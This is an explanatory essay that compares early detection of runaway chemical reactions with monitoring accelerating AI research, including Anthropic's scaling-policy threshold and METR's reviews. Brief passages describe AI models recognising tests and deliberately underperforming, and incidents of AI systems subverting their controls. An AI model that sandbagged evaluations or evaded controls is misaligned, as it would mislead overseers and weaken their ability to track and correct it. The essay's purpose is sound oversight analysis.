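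A rate-of-rise alarm goes off when the temperature climbs faster than a set limit, such as 0.01 °C per second. Choosing the limit requires knowing a safe rate of rise, but not a safe temperature. An operator who heats the vessel on purpose can also trigger the alarm.

Thomas and Bowes proposed in 1961 that engineers look for acceleration instead. By their test a reaction is out of control if the temperature is rising and the rise is getting faster:

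dT/dt > 0 and d²T/dt² > 0

This ignores the cooling system. In 1986 Hub and Jones brought it in by comparing the reactor temperature T with the jacket temperature Tj:

d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − Tj)/dt > 0

When an operator warms a batch through the jacket, the jacket heats up first and the reactor follows. In a runaway, the reactor heats itself, and its temperature rises faster than the jacket's. A test based on this difference needs only two thermometers and no knowledge of the chemistry, and many plants have adopted it. It works poorly for autocatalytic reactions, in which a product speeds up the reaction. These accelerate even in a safe batch, so the alarm always goes off unless an engineer sets both alarm limits somewhat above zero.

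### How noise defeats a simple test

Acceleration is much harder to measure than temperature. In the earlier worked example of an 11-minute runaway that starts at 180 °C, the mixture warms by about 1.5 K a minute at first, and that rate grows by about 0.14 K a minute every minute. Suppose a thermometer with a random error of 0.1 K gives a reading every ten seconds.

The alarm system can calculate the rate of warming by subtracting each reading from the next, with a typical error of 0.85 K per minute, which is poor but usable. It can then calculate the acceleration by subtracting each rate from the next, but the typical error is almost 9 K per minute per minute, about 60 times the true value. In a perfectly steady reactor, the calculated acceleration would be positive about half the time.

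The usual remedy is to fit a smooth curve through several readings. With one minute of readings, the error in the rate falls to about 0.11 K a minute. It takes about three minutes of readings for the acceleration to stand out clearly from the noise, which is more than a quarter of the time available.

Casson, Salzano and Maschio (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Thermal Stability Criteria of Hydrogen Peroxide*, tried different amounts of smoothing on data from two grams of hydrogen peroxide solution decomposing in a test cell. With light smoothing, the second derivative was mostly noise. With heavier smoothing, Hub and Jones's test gave a warning at minute 46, six minutes before the temperature spike. Adding pressure as a second measurement didn't help, because the pressure jumped only when the temperature did. A signal combining the two gave its first warning at minute 52, as the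 temperature spiked.

### What divergence measures

Fernanda Strozzi and José Manuel Zaldívar used another approach, borrowed from chaos theory. Like Ball and Gray with the nitroglycerine reactor, they asked whether small differences between similar states grow or die away.

Temperature and conversion (the fraction of reactant that has reacted) together describe a simple batch at any moment. On a graph of one against the other, the batch is a point that moves along a path. Several copies of the batch that start at almost the same temperature and conversion form a small cloud of points. In a safe batch the cloud shrinks, because the coolant pulls every copy towards the coolant's temperature and the reactant runs out in all of them. In a runaway the cloud spreads out, because a copy that is slightly hotter reacts faster and gets hotter still, so its point moves away from the others.

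Divergence is the rate at which the area of this cloud grows, as a fraction of its current area. If it stays constant for a time Δt, then

area afterwards = area before · exp(div · Δt)

At a divergence of +0.1 per minute, the area doubles in about seven minutes. At −0.1 per minute, it halves in the same time.

For a single reaction whose rate is proportional to the remaining reactant, the divergence follows from the heat and mass balances:

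div = k · [ΔTad · (1 − X) · E/(RT²) − 1] − 1/tc

Here k is the rate constant, X the conversion and ΔTad the adiabatic temperature rise. The cooling time tc is how long the reactor would take to close 63% of the gap between its temperature and the coolant's if the reaction stopped. The first term in the bracket is how much one extra degree adds to heat production, and −1/tc is how much it adds to heat removal. Semenov's balance compares the same two slopes. The −1 accounts for the reactant being used up as the batch proceeds, which Semenov's balance ignores.

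Suppose ΔTad is 100 K, RT²/E is 10 K and the cooling time is 30 minutes. At the start of the batch the divergence is 9k − 1/30 per minute, so it becomes positive once the reaction consumes more than about 0.4% of the reactant per minute. By 90% conversion, so little reactant is left that the bracketed term has fallen to zero, and the divergence can't be positive at any temperature.

By this criterion, a reactor is in runaway if the divergence is positive on any part of its path. *A general criterion to define runaway limits in chemical reactors* (Zaldívar, Cano and colleagues, 2003) applied it to batch, semibatch and continuous reactors with one or several reactions. A positive value means the reactor has become sensitive, so a slight disturbance will grow. It doesn't show how hot the reactor will get, and a mixture with little energy left can pass through a sensitive period without harm.

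The criterion can also miss a runaway, because divergence is a sum. Suppose temperature differences grow by 10% a minute while differences in some other quantity, such as the temperature of the incoming coolant, shrink by 50% a minute. The sum is negative, so no alarm goes off even though the temperature is running away. Copelli and colleagues showed that the terms for the temperature controller can cause this failure in semibatch reactors. Their version of the criterion includes only the terms that affect how fast the reaction produces heat.

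### Reconstructing it from thermometers

Plants rarely have a sensor for conversion, and they can't run several copies of a batch side by side. The method in Zaldivar and Strozzi's patent avoids both problems by using only temperature readings.

1. Three thermometers sit as far apart as possible in the reactor. Their readings differ slightly, and these three readings take the place of three copies of the batch.
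2. A filter removes some of the noise.
3. The computer pairs each thermometer's current reading with its own reading from a short time earlier. The pair stands in for temperature and conversion, because two batches at the same temperature but different conversions will usually have warmed at different rates.
4. To choose the delay, the computer checks how long it takes for readings to stop resembling earlier ones.
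5. The three pairs are three points on a graph. The computer calculates the area they span, waits, and calculates it again.
6. The divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two areas, divided by the time between them. If it is positive, the alarm goes off.

If the area grows from 0.020 to 0.022 square kelvin in ten seconds, for example, the divergence is ln(1.1)/10, or about 0.01 per second.

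The third step relies on a theorem about reconstructing a system from delayed readings of one variable. The theorem guarantees that the reconstruction works if the number of delayed readings is at least one more than twice the number of true variables. With two variables, temperature and conversion, that means five readings, but the patent uses two. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so two may well be enough, though only trials can show this.

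Later versions often calculate the change in area (or in volume, with more coordinates) instead of the change in its logarithm, which has the same sign. According to Casson and colleagues, the criterion is equivalent to Hub and Jones's test when temperature is the only variable.

### Laboratory trials

Schmidt, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Investigation of models for online runaway detection*. They ran 16 experiments in a 1.7-litre calorimeter with acetic anhydride and methanol, whose heat-releasing reaction is well studied. In one safe run, they raised and lowered the temperature as an operator might. In a different run, they switched off the temperature control at minute 86, and the mixture ran away to 156 °C within six minutes.

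With the original thresholds of zero, all three tests went off so often that nobody could have told the two runs apart. The team then heated and cooled the reactor with only water in it, recorded the signals this produced, and set new thresholds from them.

| Test | False alarms in the safe run, threshold of zero | False alarms after retuning | Valid alarms in the runaway after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
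| Thomas and Bowes | 935 | 246 | 100 of 210 |
| Hub and Jones | 824 | 29 | 99 of 110 |
| Divergence | 2,921 | 5 | 9 of 11 |

The retuned divergence alarm was the most trustworthy, but it went off 80% of the way from the control failure to the peak, with only 72 seconds left. Hub and Jones's test gave its first valid warning 42 seconds after the failure, with over five minutes left. A plant that needs four minutes to stop a reaction would be better off with Hub and Jones's test, even though it gives more false alarms.

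*Performance of Runaway Detection in a Batch Reactor using Thermal Runaway Criteria* (Kouhili, Vernières-Hassimi and Estel, 2022) reports a similar pattern in simulations. Across six cooling faults, Thomas and Bowes's test responded in 38 seconds on average and divergence in 65. But Thomas and Bowes's test also gave a false alarm at the start of a normal batch. The simulated readings contained little noise, and Kouhili and colleagues prefer divergence for real plants because the heavier filtering needed there would slow Thomas and Bowes's test.

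In *Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-line Methods for Detection of Thermal Runaway*, Molga and Lewak (2012) got a much earlier warning from divergence than from a neural network they had trained to predict runaways. They fed water into acetic anhydride over 1,918 seconds, and the temperature peaked at about 2,300 seconds. The divergence alarm went off at 1,000 seconds, when nearly half the water was still outside the reactor, so an operator could have prevented much of the reaction by closing a valve. The neural network gave its warning at about 2,000 seconds, which left 300 seconds before the peak, but all the water was already in. The usefulness of a warning therefore depends on how much reactant is still outside the reactor, as well as on lead time.

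Where the sensors are and what they measure can matter as much as the formula. In *Investigation of Thermal Runaway in Semibatch Chemical Reactors*, Ampelli and Maschio (2012) stopped the stirrer for 15 minutes while making an acrylic polymer. When they restarted it, the reaction resumed faster than normal and the alarm went off. The top thermometer gave the strongest signal, probably because the unreacted ingredient had collected at the surface. Divergence separated safe runs from unsafe ones more clearly than the rate of rise did, but its threshold depended on the reactor's size.

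In *An Integrated Approach for the Early Detection of Runaway Reactions*, Ampelli, Casson and Maschio (2013) used a light sensor alongside thermometers to track conversion (the share of the ingredients that has reacted). Mixing the two ingredients absorbed heat and cooled the reactor by about 3 °C, which masked the start of the runaway in the temperature readings. Adding the conversion data cut the time to a warning from about 25 seconds to about 10, but made the signal much noisier. The sensor also needs a clear liquid, and many industrial mixtures are cloudy or opaque.

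### Trials in plants

A European project turned the divergence method into a commercial device between 2001 and 2005. Cusco, Zaldívar Comenges and colleagues, who developed the device, report the results in *Prevention, Detection and Mitigation of Runaway Reactions*. In a two-litre calorimeter, the device detected runaways about 60 seconds earlier than a rate-of-rise alarm. In a 2,500-litre reactor, it detected them about ten minutes earlier. In data from one industrial reactor, recorded only every five minutes, the device's alarm came 25 minutes before the end of the record.

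The device also monitored about 150 normal batches at an Italian plant and 16 at a Spanish one without a false alarm. That is encouraging, but a device with a false-alarm rate of 1.8% per batch would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 166 batches. Schmidt and colleagues, who had so many false alarms at first, used raw readings, whereas the developers had improved the signal-to-noise ratio and adjusted the method after their first tests. The developers had also removed the jacket temperature from the calculation, because plants sometimes use the same coolant for other purposes, which changes its temperature for reasons unrelated to the reactor.

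Companies showed interest but bought few devices. In *Early warning monitoring of exothermic batch reactions*, Maestri, Omodeo Salè and Rota (2021) attribute this to noise, which causes false alarms at industrial scale. Schmidt and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no such method was in general industrial use.

Maestri and colleagues propose a plainer signal, the share of the reaction's heat that the coolant carries away:

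Ψ = heat removed / (heat removed + heat that warms the mixture)

A plant can calculate Ψ, the percentage of the reaction's heat that the cooling removes, from the flow and temperature of the cooling water and the temperature of the mixture. A value near 100% means that the cooling is keeping up, and a value near zero means that almost all the heat stays in the reactor. Ψ was tested in a 20 m³ reactor making an acrylic polymer, in a solvent that could not boil even in a full runaway. Three batches were deliberately run with faults. One had three times the normal catalyst, another had 25% too much of the main ingredient, and the third had coolant 10 °C too warm. Ψ stayed high in the normal batch but fell below 50% in each faulty one, where at least ten minutes passed between the start of the reaction and its peak.

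The 50% limit is partly arbitrary by the paper's own account. It comes from a rough estimate for a reactor 5 K hotter than its coolant, but the paper's normal batch peaked about 20 K above its coolant. The paper adds a second condition to reduce false alarms, so the plant intervenes only if the remaining reactant could also heat the mixture past its highest permitted temperature.

The newest extension concerns tubular reactors, in which the ingredients react as they flow through a pipe. In steady operation, position along the pipe takes the place of time in a batch. Andriani, Vianello and Mocellin (2026) use this in *A Refined Divergence-based Runaway Detection Criterion for Tubular Reactors* to calculate the divergence at each point along the pipe, and apply the method to a reactor that makes methane from carbon dioxide. The results show where in the reactor a disturbance would grow. They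 offer the method as a foundation for future real-time control, so its value as an alarm in a working plant has yet to be shown.

### Six readings a year

Taking a reading every ten seconds gives over 60 readings during an 11-minute runaway. An AI capability index updated every two months gives six a year, and these are noisy because a model may suit the chosen tests unusually well or badly.

Suppose each reading has a random error of 0.2 years of progress, so that the index typically places a model about ten weeks too far ahead or behind. The pace then doubles, from one year of progress per year to two. A monitor who fits a straight line to the readings since the change gets the new pace with a standard error of

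noise / √(sum of squared distances of the reading dates from their average)

The table starts with a reading at the moment of the change. It assumes the monitor raises the alarm when the measured pace is more than two standard errors above the old pace. This threshold gives about a 2% chance of a false alarm at each check.

| Time since the pace doubled | Readings | Standard error, against a change of 1 | Chance that the check detects the doubling |
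|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 | 0.85 | 21% |
| 6 months | 4 | 0.54 | 45% |
| 8 months | 5 | 0.38 | 74% |
| 10 months | 6 | 0.29 | 93% |
| 12 months | 7 | 0.23 | 99% |

Six months after the pace of progress doubles, the monitor would more likely than not see nothing unusual. After eight months it has a good chance of detecting the change, but the laboratory has made as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. If a leading model takes about three months to train, the laboratory has had time to train two more. A real monitor would do worse than the table shows, because the calculations treat the old pace and the date of the change as known exactly.

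The chemical engineer also gets seven readings, but in one minute. With the 0.1 K thermometer, these readings are enough to measure a warming rate of 1.5 K a minute to within about 7%, with ten minutes to spare.

A test for acceleration, like Hub and Jones's, would be slower still. If the pace of AI progress rose steadily, from one to two over the first year and to three over the second, the standard error on the acceleration after twelve months would be 1.6, against a true value of 1. The standard error would take about 20 months to fall to half the true value, and by then the pace would be 2.7 times the original. An index like this can therefore eventually show that progress has sped up, but it is far too slow to detect continued acceleration in time, and continued acceleration is what distinguishes a self-sustaining loop from a single jump.

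More frequent readings help only to a limited extent. With weekly readings of the same quality, the standard error would still be 0.69 after three months, but would fall to a useful 0.26 after six. These figures assume that each week's error is random and independent. If the same tests overrate the same family of models every time, the error repeats and averaging doesn't reduce it.

The divergence method needs even more data, since it requires estimating a suitable delay before calculating anything else. Its central idea is easier to apply to AI research. A laboratory could give several similar teams the same computing power and slightly different starting points, then watch whether the leading team's advantage grew. The teams would have to stop sharing discoveries for the comparison to work, which would be a large sacrifice for a laboratory in a race. Comparing rival laboratories is easier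 but less informative, because the ones behind can copy the leader and close a gap that would otherwise have widened.

### Measuring the research instead of its results

A better index would help, but signals from inside an AI laboratory may come faster. Reactor operators watch the temperature, but they also check the stirrer, the weight of the feed tank and the flow of cooling water, which can reveal a fault before the mixture heats up. The equivalent for AI is to measure how a laboratory does its research as well as how good its models are.

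*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a set of such metrics and recommends that companies and outside organisations start tracking them. The metrics cover how much of the research AI does, how this affects progress and whether people can still oversee the work. Three of them show how much the quality of the signals varies.

One possible signal is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than salaries. It should rise as AI takes over work from people, and accountants already collect most of the data. But it also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments. A thermometer in a jacket that serves several reactors has a similar problem, because its reading doesn't show which reactor is heating up.

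Another early-warning signal is how researchers divide their time. If they stop writing code and spend their days checking what AI has written, the research process has changed, probably before the effects appear in the next model. Laboratories could collect much of this data from computer logs every week instead of asking researchers to remember how they spent their time.

The third is the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert the controls on them. This matters for safety whatever the pace of research, but it is a poor measure of that pace. If incidents rise from four a month to eight, the difference of four has a standard error of about 3.5, so it could easily be due to chance. The count also rises when a company looks harder for incidents.

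Epoch AI has proposed a scale that grades research work by how far AI, rather than a person, leads it. This is attractive because such a scale could reveal a change sooner than the capability index. Anthropic's lightly supervised AI work rose from 1% to 26% in five months, a jump that would be clear even if the classification were off by several percentage points. A doubled pace would probably still be hidden in the capability index after the same five months.

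This signal has a different weakness. Nobody knows how to convert the share of work AI leads into research speed. AI might take over a quarter of the work because that quarter was easy, and the pace would hardly change if the remaining work was the bottleneck. The share also can't exceed 100%. The odds of AI leading a piece of work rose about 35-fold between March and August. If they rose by the same factor again, the share would be about 92% by January 2027, and from then on it would barely move however fast research went. The signal is most useful now, while the share can still rise substantially. Someone outside the company should check how staff classify their work.

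A laboratory could also adapt Maestri's Ψ by tracking the share of AI-written code, experiments and conclusions that a person has carefully checked. If AI output grows while the number of careful checks stays the same, this share falls immediately, so the laboratory can see the change without waiting for a new model. Defining a careful check is hard, because a company under pressure could keep the share up by approving work more quickly.

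### Looking back for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI published the test for acceleration that pointed to reasoning models as the likely cause. OpenAI had released the first of these models about 19 months earlier, in September 2024. Epoch AI wasn't trying to give early warning, and someone who checked every month could have found the change sooner. Still, a careful test of this kind is better at confirming an acceleration than at warning of one.

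The same is true of METR's factor of 1.9 for Anthropic, which compares two periods and took months of privileged access to interpret. Such assessments are useful for calibrating quicker, cruder signals. If AI's share of the work had risen sharply before each acceleration that a later study confirmed, monitors would have a reason to trust a sharp rise in that share the next time.

### Asking people how much faster they are

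Surveying researchers every week costs a company almost nothing, but the answers may be unreliable because people are poor judges of their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it.

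People therefore reported a speedup when they had slowed down, and they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. A constant error would be tolerable in an alarm, because a doubling of reported speed would still mean that true speed had doubled. But nobody has shown that the error is constant, and it could easily change as the tools do more of the work where users can't see it.

The result is old, and today's tools are far better. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, the original programmers seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, though the range of uncertainty still included no effect. Unlike a thermometer reading, the repeat also depended on which tasks participants chose to submit. Many held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably removed the tasks where it helped most. As AI tools improve, trials like this become harder to run and their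 results become more important.

A laboratory could avoid some of these problems by giving randomly chosen teams a new model a few weeks before the others. Everyone would still have AI, so few people would refuse to take part, and the comparison would show what the new model adds. It would miss benefits that take more than a few weeks to appear, such as better choices of research projects. But it would measure research speed with each new model, instead of producing a figure for AI in general that is out of date by the time it is published.

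### Saturated tests

A thermometer whose scale ends at 150 °C can't show that a reactor has reached 200 °C. AI tests have a similar limit, and they become unreliable well before scores reach it. On a test of equally hard questions, the score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises, and near the top a large gain in ability adds only a point or two. With the same number of questions, the chance error in estimated ability is 2.3 times as large for a model that answers 95% correctly as for one that answers 50% correctly, and 3.6 times as large at 98%.

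If this happened to every test in the index, noise of 0.2 years would become 0.46 years at a score of 95%. The standard error on the new pace would then be 0.52 after a full year, about as large as the original index's was after six months. Errors in the answer key make the problem worse, because they keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

The usual answer is to write harder tests. Evaluators then need to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, as an engineer would put a new thermometer in a vessel before removing the old one. Otherwise, a change in the slope of the index could come from switching tests.

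### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a thermometer, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. It might act more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or perform below its real ability. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins et al., 2025) reported that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not yet as well as people could.

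Test recognition is a worse problem for a monitor than random error. Random errors shrink when evaluators add more tests, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones too, so the results can all be wrong in the same direction. The error may also grow as models improve. An index could then level off while real ability kept rising, and a monitor might mistake this for good news. In the ESCIS accident with the unmixed layers, by contrast, the sensor correctly measured the temperature of the liquid around it.

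Records of ordinary work offer a partial check on test results. If a model scores poorly on tests of AI research but the laboratory keeps giving it more research to do, either the tests understate its ability or the laboratory is relying on it too much. These records have their own biases, but they don't depend on a model believing that a test is real. This is another reason to collect figures on who leads the work, even though they are a poor measure of how fast it is going.

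### Setting the sensitivity on quiet years

Schmidt and colleagues made their alarms usable by first running the reactor with water, which can be heated and cooled but can't run away. AI laboratories could similarly test a proposed alarm on their own records from the years before AI contributed much to research. The pace of research still changed in those years because of new chips, hiring and better training methods, so an alarm that would have gone off every few months needs a higher threshold or a second condition.

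The threshold would then reflect how much the signal moves for ordinary reasons, rather than someone's guess. But laboratories began recording some of the most useful signals only recently, so there are no quiet years of data to test a threshold on. For those signals, a monitor could start with a threshold that is probably too sensitive, count the false alarms over the first few months, and raise the threshold only after finding out what caused each one.

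## Setting limits that trigger a fixed response

Chemical plants decide in advance at what temperature or pressure repair work ends and what everyone does next. Alarms alert operators to a problem but don't set a point at which to stop trying to fix it. Operators who think they have nearly found a fault will usually keep working for another minute, and in a runaway they may have needed that minute to get out.

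### From normal range to safe operating limit

Plants set several nested limits on each important measurement. Within the normal range, the control system makes small corrections by itself. If the measurement leaves that range, an alarm alerts an operator to find the fault. If it moves further out, it triggers an automatic shutdown, called a trip. The outermost limit is the safe operating limit.

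The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) defines a safe operating limit as a value beyond which nobody intentionally runs the process, because the equipment may be about to fail. At that value, "corrective action ceases and immediate predetermined actions are taken". The definition appears in *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which also investigated the T2 explosion. The report also quotes the process-safety author Ian Sutton on how an operator who sees something abnormal has to judge, often quickly and under pressure, whether it is "trouble" or an "emergency". With a limit, engineers can make that judgement months earlier, without the time pressure.

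Suppose a tank holds the finished product of the earlier worked example at 80 °C. The reactants are gone, so only the slow decomposition can heat it. A plant might choose these settings:

| Setting | Temperature | Time to the peak if no heat escapes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range | up to 85 °C | 5 days or more | none |
| Alarm | 100 °C | about 36 hours | operators look for the fault |
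| Trip | 130 °C | just under 4 hours | the control system turns on full cooling |
| Safe operating limit | 150 °C | about 1 hour | operators stop looking, flood the tank with cold solvent and leave |

### Working backwards from the response

The limit of 150 °C depends on how long the response takes. Suppose flooding the tank takes 20 minutes, and people first need 10 minutes to check the reading and reach the valve. The engineer doubles the total to an hour, because people are slower in an emergency than in a drill. From 150 °C, the decomposition takes an hour to peak. From 160 °C it would take only 33 minutes, barely longer than the response takes when everything goes well. If the flooding started automatically, the engineer could leave out the 10 minutes and raise the limit to 157 °C.

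The alarm has to come earlier, by however long the plant allows for troubleshooting. If that is half an hour, the latest acceptable alarm is at about 144 °C, only 6 K below the limit. The plant in the table can set its alarm as low as 100 °C because nothing in normal operation comes near that temperature.

In other cases, even the lowest alarm setting that doesn't go off during normal operation may leave too little time to respond. An alarm is then not enough, and the plant needs an automatic trip or a different process.

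### Too many alarms

Alarms are easy to add, so plants accumulate them. Suppose a control room has 500 alarms, and each goes off needlessly once a month. Operators then see about 16 false alarms a day, or 12,000 for each real emergency if one comes every two years. An operator with that experience will reasonably silence the next alarm and carry on.

Alarms also come in bunches, since one failed pump can disturb dozens of readings. HSE's investigation found that two operators had 275 alarms to deal with in the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994. That is an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Under CCPS guidance, engineers should therefore justify each alarm by establishing whether the plant needs it, what the operator should do when it goes off, and how urgently. Operators also need training to recognise the few alarms that mark a safe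 operating limit.

### Eighteen minutes in Louisville

D.D. Williamson, a subsidiary of the Swiss company Givaudan, made caramel colouring in Louisville, Kentucky, by heating sugar syrup with other ingredients. Its Reactor 6 held 2,500 gallons (about 9,500 litres). Steam and carbon dioxide left through a vent valve, and the steam carried away heat. A control computer opened and closed the valve to hold the pressure steady.

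The plant's safe operating limits for this reactor were 75 psig and 355 °F (179 °C). Under its written procedure, staff were to pull the fire alarm and evacuate if they could not control the reaction and the pressure approached the limit. On 12 November 2024, they were making a product that they had made in that reactor at least four times in the previous month.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:17 pm | Operators set the targets at 12 psig and 300 °F (149 °C), as the recipe requires |
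| 2:39 | The vent valve closes without a command, and the pressure rises above 12 psig |
| 2:40 | The computer commands the valve to open fully, but it stays closed while steam continues to heat the batch |
| 2:47 | The temperature passes 300 °F, and the computer switches from steam to cooling water |
| 2:52 | The reactor's symbol on the control-room screen turns red |
| 2:53 | A maintenance technician tries to open the valve with a wrench and fails |
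| 2:54:04 | The pressure reaches the limit of 75 psig; the emergency relief opens, and the pressure dips before climbing again |
| 2:56 | The temperature reaches the limit of 355 °F |
| 2:57:41 | The reactor bursts, after a last recorded peak of 237 psig |

The control room was 40 feet (12 metres) away and was not built to withstand a blast. It collapsed, killing the technician and a rail operator whose workstation was there. Three other employees were seriously injured. The reactor's shell, which weighed about 2,000 pounds, came to rest against a house 245 feet away.

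The staff had been watching the readings before the symbol turned red, and they were trying to explain behaviour they had never seen. But key employees didn't know the limits or the required response, although the company had certificates showing that operators had reviewed its procedures. The plant had no alarm or screen message for either limit. The CSB concluded that if someone had pulled the fire alarm at 2:54:04, people would have had about 3.5 minutes to leave the building.

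The written procedure was also poor, because "cannot be controlled" and "approaches" both call for judgement, and a technician still trying to fix the equipment may well believe that control is possible. The evacuation plan was flawed too, because debris and a fallen power line kept the survivors from reaching the planned assembly point. People who had gathered there before the explosion might not have been safe.

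The limits were the highest pressure and temperature for which the vessel was rated, not values derived from the time an evacuation takes. An earlier warning was feasible. None of the six similar batches the CSB examined exceeded 12.5 psig or 300 °F at this stage, so an alarm set at 20 psig would not have sounded in any of them. On 12 November the pressure rose from 12 to 75 psig in about 15 minutes. If it rose steadily, it would have passed 20 psig at about 2:41, with 16 minutes left and the steam still on.

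### The tests that changed two reactors

The company already had evidence of the danger. A vessel had exploded at the same site in 2003, killing one worker. Under a settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency, the company set its safe operating limits in 2011 and tested the ingredients of one recipe, Product 034, in 2012. In a closed container, the mixture heated itself and produced a lot of gas.

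A consultant concluded that the reactors used for Product 034 needed larger relief valves. In 2013 the company replaced the valves on Reactors 3 and 4, enlarging the openings from 4.2 to 10.3 square inches. It left Reactors 1 and 2 unchanged because they didn't make that product, and it never tested which ingredient was responsible. After the 2024 explosion, the CSB found that the sugar alone could undergo a runaway reaction, and everything the plant made was based on sugar.

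The engineering manager who had led the tests left in 2017. When the company installed Reactors 5 and 6 in 2021, it copied the smaller valve from Reactor 2 and skipped a hazard analysis because the design was a copy. According to the CSB, preventing the rupture would have required a relief system four times as large, so even the new valves on Reactors 3 and 4, at about 2.5 times the old size, might have been too small for this batch.

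A pressure limit of 75 psig is reasonable if the relief system can hold the pressure there, but Reactor 6's relief system couldn't. The temperature limit was worse, because the largest release of heat in the CSB's tests began at 243 °F (117 °C), which is below the recipe's target temperature. The normal range was therefore safe only while the vent worked.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

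AI companies have written limits for automated research as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, describes two ways of crossing its threshold. One is that AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The new pace must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
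2. It must be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to the automation" of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
3. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The doubling refers to overall progress, not researcher productivity. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in the same time.

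This wording improves the limit in two ways. It applies as soon as Anthropic expects a doubling, even if none has been measured. It also requires only a plausible link to AI, which is easier to establish than proof when hiring and computing power are growing at the same time.

The third condition is less reassuring. Suppose progress from other sources slows and AI makes up the difference, so the overall pace stays level. In July, Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, because the trend might just continue. A reactor can likewise hold a steady temperature with its cooling valve wide open, which worries operators because it has no cooling to spare. If the other sources recovered, for example because new data centres opened, the overall pace could jump.

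Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company first adopted a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had changed it four times by July 2026. It described the April 2026 change as a clarification in response to readers' questions.

### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Anthropic assesses itself against the threshold in a risk report every three to six months. The first report, in February 2026, rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR later published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

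Anthropic published the second report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report disclosed an internal model that the company had no plans to release. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the rating for automated research was now "low", but that Anthropic was less confident in it because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

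In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

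METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, alongside its main assessment of Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed METR's "early warning threshold" by then.

No estimate of this kind is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the error in the 1.97 estimate was similar to that in METR's later estimate, which ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true acceleration exceeded 2 was about 46%.

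An engineer would allow for the error by acting earlier. With an error of that size, Anthropic would have to respond to any estimate above about 1.54 to have a 95% chance of detecting a true doubling. This limit would cause some false alarms. If the true pace were 1.3 times the old one, about 14% of estimates would exceed 1.54. The private August estimate and the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model were both well above the limit.

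### The November filings

In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, compared the policy's wording with METR's assessment and concluded on 6 November that the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So METR and Anthropic may still disagree about July, but both consider the limit relevant now.

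The amended filing came 118 days after 15 July, when METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for progress that used to take nearly eight months. For much of that time, people were still working out what the measured value was. In Louisville, the gauges were accurate to within a few pounds, but people lost time because they didn't know what the readings meant. Anthropic's staff knew which number mattered but had no way to measure conclusively whether they had reached it.

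### What Anthropic must do after crossing it

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold. It will

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers,
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems,
- assess the behaviour of its models systematically,
- improve its own testing of safeguards until it finds more weaknesses than outside bounty hunters do,
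- publish risk reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert.

None of these slows the research. Anthropic also describes what the whole industry should be able to show at this point, such as a strong argument that thieves, insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe. But it doesn't commit to meeting that standard on its own.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will hold back development until it can make the strong argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race with less careful companies, which is the situation many people worry about. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

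The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. If the decision rests largely on the argument that competitors are no safer, the board and the trust must approve it. The officer, Sam McCandlish, is also a co-founder. Brinsa reports that McCandlish responded to METR's findings by writing that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

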